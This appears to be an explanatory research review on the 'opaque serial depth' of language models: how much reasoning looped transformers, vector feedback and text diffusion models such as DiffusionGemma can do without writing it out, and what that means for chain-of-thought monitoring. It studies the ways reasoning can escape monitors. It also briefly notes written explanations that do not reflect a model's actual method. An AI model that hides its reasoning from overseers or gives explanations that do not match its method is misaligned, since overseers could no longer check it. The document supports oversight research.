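| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log₂ T + log₂ D) | 2,800 |
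| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log₂ D | About 231,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | L × T × (log₂ T + log₂ D) | About 46 million |

The last row describes latent reasoning, in which a model carries its steps forward as internal numbers. One early design, COCONUT, feeds the final vector of each pass back in as the next input, with no token in between. Each reasoning step adds a whole forward pass to the unreadable path. If a model could also save unreadable memories and build on them in later conversations, neither its number of layers nor the length of its text would limit the length of that path.

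The recurrent row applies to networks with nonlinear state updates. Linear recurrences such as Mamba's run one token at a time in use, but a chip can also combine their steps in pairs, so their depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's. Here too, the designs that train fast on parallel chips are the ones with little opaque depth.

### What counts as readable

These figures depend heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at a point, or by considering what training rewarded. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second idea into a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted a measure that a developer could calculate before training a model.

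Under their rule, a model's output is a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions. The model must have originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The output's symbols must get their meanings from that material, which excludes vectors and newly invented tokens. Developers must not have retrained the model to treat the symbols as a code for something else, such as another network's internal activity.

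Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break the rule, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled, so text that nobody can follow may count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible a model's reasoning will be.

They also count steps more generously. Any operation on two 32-bit numbers counts as one step, so several small operations can merge into one. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490, although the model is the same. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

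L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 1,048,576 tokens, this is

100 × (4 × 14 + 20 + 17) = 9,300.

Doubling the width would add 400 steps and doubling the length of the text would add 100, but doubling the number of layers would add 9,300. Running the whole stack ten times before each token would raise the depth to 93,000.

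Depth has grown slowly among open-weight models. It rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so a model needs about 16 times as many parameters per token to become twice as deep. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text exceeded a depth of 17,000.

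Two recent Chinese models are unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi K3 uses a form of linear attention whose running state adds serial steps, and Sheffield and colleagues consider this a real, if modest, reason for concern. They regard DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure as a flaw in their measure. Each of its 61 layers twice performs a repetitive calculation that rescales 16 numbers, taking 100 steps each time:

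61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 steps.

The calculation has no learned weights, so it can't contain reasoning. Without it, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. A long path matters only if the network can do something useful along it, which the measure doesn't account for.

### Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before producing an output. A model that runs 32 layers twice performs as many successive steps as one with 64 ordinary layers, but stores the weights of only 32. This saves memory on the chip, though each extra loop still takes computation.

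Huginn, the deepest published example, has 3.5 billion parameters. It trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. According to the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Ouro used only four loops, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. In some experiments, performance became unpredictable when a model ran more loops than it had trained with. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether a frontier model could use hundreds of loops.

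GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, may have this design. The Information, a technology publication, reported that it does, and Fortune (2026) described safety experts' worry that the model would do more of its reasoning outside its text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused and said that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's.

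If OpenAI measures depth as others do, this rules out dozens of loops through a full-sized stack, but not a noticeable increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, pointed out that the number of loops might also be a setting that OpenAI could raise later. Making a conventional model deeper means training more layers.

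A looped model can still write out its reasoning. Raschka notes that repeated layers add hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers do, and that a larger model might also need fewer written steps. So there is little reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary model of the same depth.

One variant would remove the limit. To save memory, Huginn's designers proposed letting different loops share the same stored keys and values. An early loop at one token could then use the output of a late loop at the previous token, so a computation could continue from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the opaque depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text, even with a few loops per token.

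### Feeding the final vector back

The token bottleneck throws away most of what a pass has worked out. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, tried to recover it. Their model still writes a token at every step, but the next pass starts from a combination of that token and the previous pass's final vector:

input = W₁h × σ(W₂e)

Here h is the final vector, e is the token's vector, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, so the token determines how much of each part of W₁h remains. This adds less than 1% to the computation when the model generates text.

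Training is harder because every position now depends on the final vector at the position before. Wang and colleagues got around this much as Danieli's team did with recurrent networks. They ran the whole text through the model in parallel, shifted each final vector to the next position, and ran the model again. A model trained with one or two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this.

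The next table gives the percentage of maths and coding problems that 1-billion-parameter models solved after instruction tuning. The first two columns are for a single model, with the same weights, run with the feedback off and on. This model trained on 400 billion tokens, but its extra passes made the run take as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
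|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

Feedback helped on every test, though the gains in coding were small. It also shortened the written reasoning of a model that had not yet been instruction-tuned, as one would expect if the vector carries some of the intermediate results. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the model was then imitating solutions that an ordinary transformer had written out in full.

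Wang and colleagues say that feedback doesn't increase the order of serial depth during generation. This is compatible with Redwood's warning about the design, because they are describing total depth and Redwood is concerned with opaque depth, the part that doesn't go through text. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens can already perform 1,000 passes in a row, with each result going through text. Feedback leaves the total about the same but lets the model perform those 1,000 passes without going through text. In the 100-layer example above, the opaque depth would rise from 9,300 to about 9.3 million.

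The hardware reason for avoiding such feedback is also weaker than it was, because training with it no longer has to proceed one token at a time. Generation has always had to proceed that way, even without feedback.

### What DiffusionGemma passes between drafts

Text diffusion models make the choice of bottleneck especially important. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, fills a canvas of 256 tokens over up to 48 steps. Each step passes to the next a draft of the text and, for every position, a vector that averages the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely at a position, the vector can represent both.

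In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's opaque serial depth in two ways. If nobody can read the vectors, all 48 steps form one hidden computation with a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If the vectors are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The larger figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

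To find out which figure was more realistic, the researchers removed information from the vectors. The model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science didn't fall when they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% at each position, or when they kept only the eight most likely tokens.

They then used 800 prompts from real users to check whether the remaining tokens made sense. With the 3% threshold, even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled a word in the final text at the same position or within ten places of it. So the vectors mostly contained guesses about the final text. The top-eight rule left more tokens unexplained, particularly in later steps, when the model already assigned most of the probability to one word and the other seven were probably noise.

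Sheffield and colleagues would still use the larger figure, because the human text the model learned from contained no averages of tokens. The results for this model support the smaller figure. But Engels and colleagues could run their tests only after training, and they warn that extensive reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read. Redwood's rule is better suited to deciding whether to build such a model.

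A reader who sees every draft still can't see how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step its best guess was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the square roots further down the page, then went back and changed the answer to 8. The reasoning helped produce the answer, although in the finished text it appears to explain an answer the model already had. A model that writes from left to right can't revise an answer this way.

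In another test, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depended on earlier ones, writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it. Because the final answer left out a digit necessary for the calculation, a reader would have needed the intermediate drafts to follow the method.

These were individual examples, and the model often settled on a wrong answer too early to correct it. *Monitoring Monitorability* provides a wider set of tests, which measure how well a reader can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes. On these tests, DiffusionGemma's written reasoning and answers were about as informative as Gemma 4's, even though it wrote less and longer chains of thought are typically more informative. However, its answers usually filled several canvases, which it writes in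 order, so much of the reasoning still had to pass through finished text.

### How much can a model do without writing?

A bound of 9,300 steps is a poor guide to which problems a model can solve. A network can track 100 shuffles in about seven rounds by combining them in pairs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves more generally that a transformer can track states and determine whether points in a graph are connected if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. One pass of a large model therefore has more than enough steps to solve many problems that look long and serial.

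Researchers also disagree about how low a bound must be to offer any reassurance. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, reported that the circuit complexity experts he asked think a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Irving considers a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, had proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. The number of loops this threshold allows depends on how operations are counted. Roger counts about 400 in one pass of GPT-3, which would allow 250 loops, while Redwood's formula gives about 8,000, which would allow only 12.

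A model may also leave most of its available depth unused. The full-bandwidth transformer can in principle carry a hidden calculation across hundreds of tokens. Yet Wang and colleagues reconstructed its internal state from the finished text in three parallel passes, and the reconstruction predicted the same next token as the original 99.88% of the time. Three passes can follow the feedback directly across only a few tokens. The model therefore seems to have relied on short chains of hidden calculation, at least in the four maths solutions they examined, which averaged 420 tokens. Training that rewarded longer chains might produce them.

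It is more informative to measure what models can do when they aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as pretraining lowers a model's perplexity, and that some changes to the architecture improve it too. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend when it tested models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning.

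The link with perplexity makes sense because, in pretraining, a model predicts each token in a single forward pass, and human text often leaves out intermediate steps. A model that learns to predict the next line of a proof or the answer to a sum has to do some of the missing steps internally. Better training can therefore increase unwritten reasoning without adding layers, by teaching the model to use its existing layers more effectively.

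Depth probably still matters. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, estimated the longest tasks, measured by human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the experiments on open-weight models suggested that this length doubled with 1.3 times as many layers. If this held over a wider range, twice as many layers would mean tasks about six times as long. But several other factors could have affected the result, and the post's author has little confidence in the exact figure. Running the same layers again may also help less than adding new ones.

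Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. Engels and colleagues cite work in which recent models did better at maths when they could produce meaningless filler before answering. In an ordinary transformer, filler gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of hidden steps the model can do in sequence. A longer chain of thought therefore isn't always a sign that the model needed more sequential steps.

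These causes are hard to separate in Astra's case. OpenAI found in tests that its chain of thought was less informative about its behaviour than those of earlier models. Greater depth could explain this, and Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with it. Pachocki said the general decline has causes that don't depend on changes to the architecture. Better pretraining is an obvious candidate. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed without knowing Astra's depth and having a comparable model that lacks the change.

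The argument from depth also doesn't guarantee that written reasoning is accurate. It applies only to problems too long for a single pass. Claude could add 36 and 59 internally, so its explanation didn't have to match its method. For a calculation of 1,000 dependent steps, the text has to include intermediate results, but it may mix them with irrelevant remarks or express them in an unusual way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect chains of thought to be readable mainly because models learn to write from people, and they note that heavy training on solving problems could make models write less like people.

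*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written reasoning steps more closely than smaller models do, regardless of what training came after pretraining. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since a model can get better at working without written steps and still use them when it has them.

Reasoning remains partly accessible when it moves out of text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that reason in words with models that reason in vectors, after adding a hint to the question. For both kinds of model, the most reliable way to tell whether a model had relied on the hint was to train a probe on its internal activity as it gave the answer. Such a probe can detect that the hint mattered, but a researcher would still have to work out what the model did with it.
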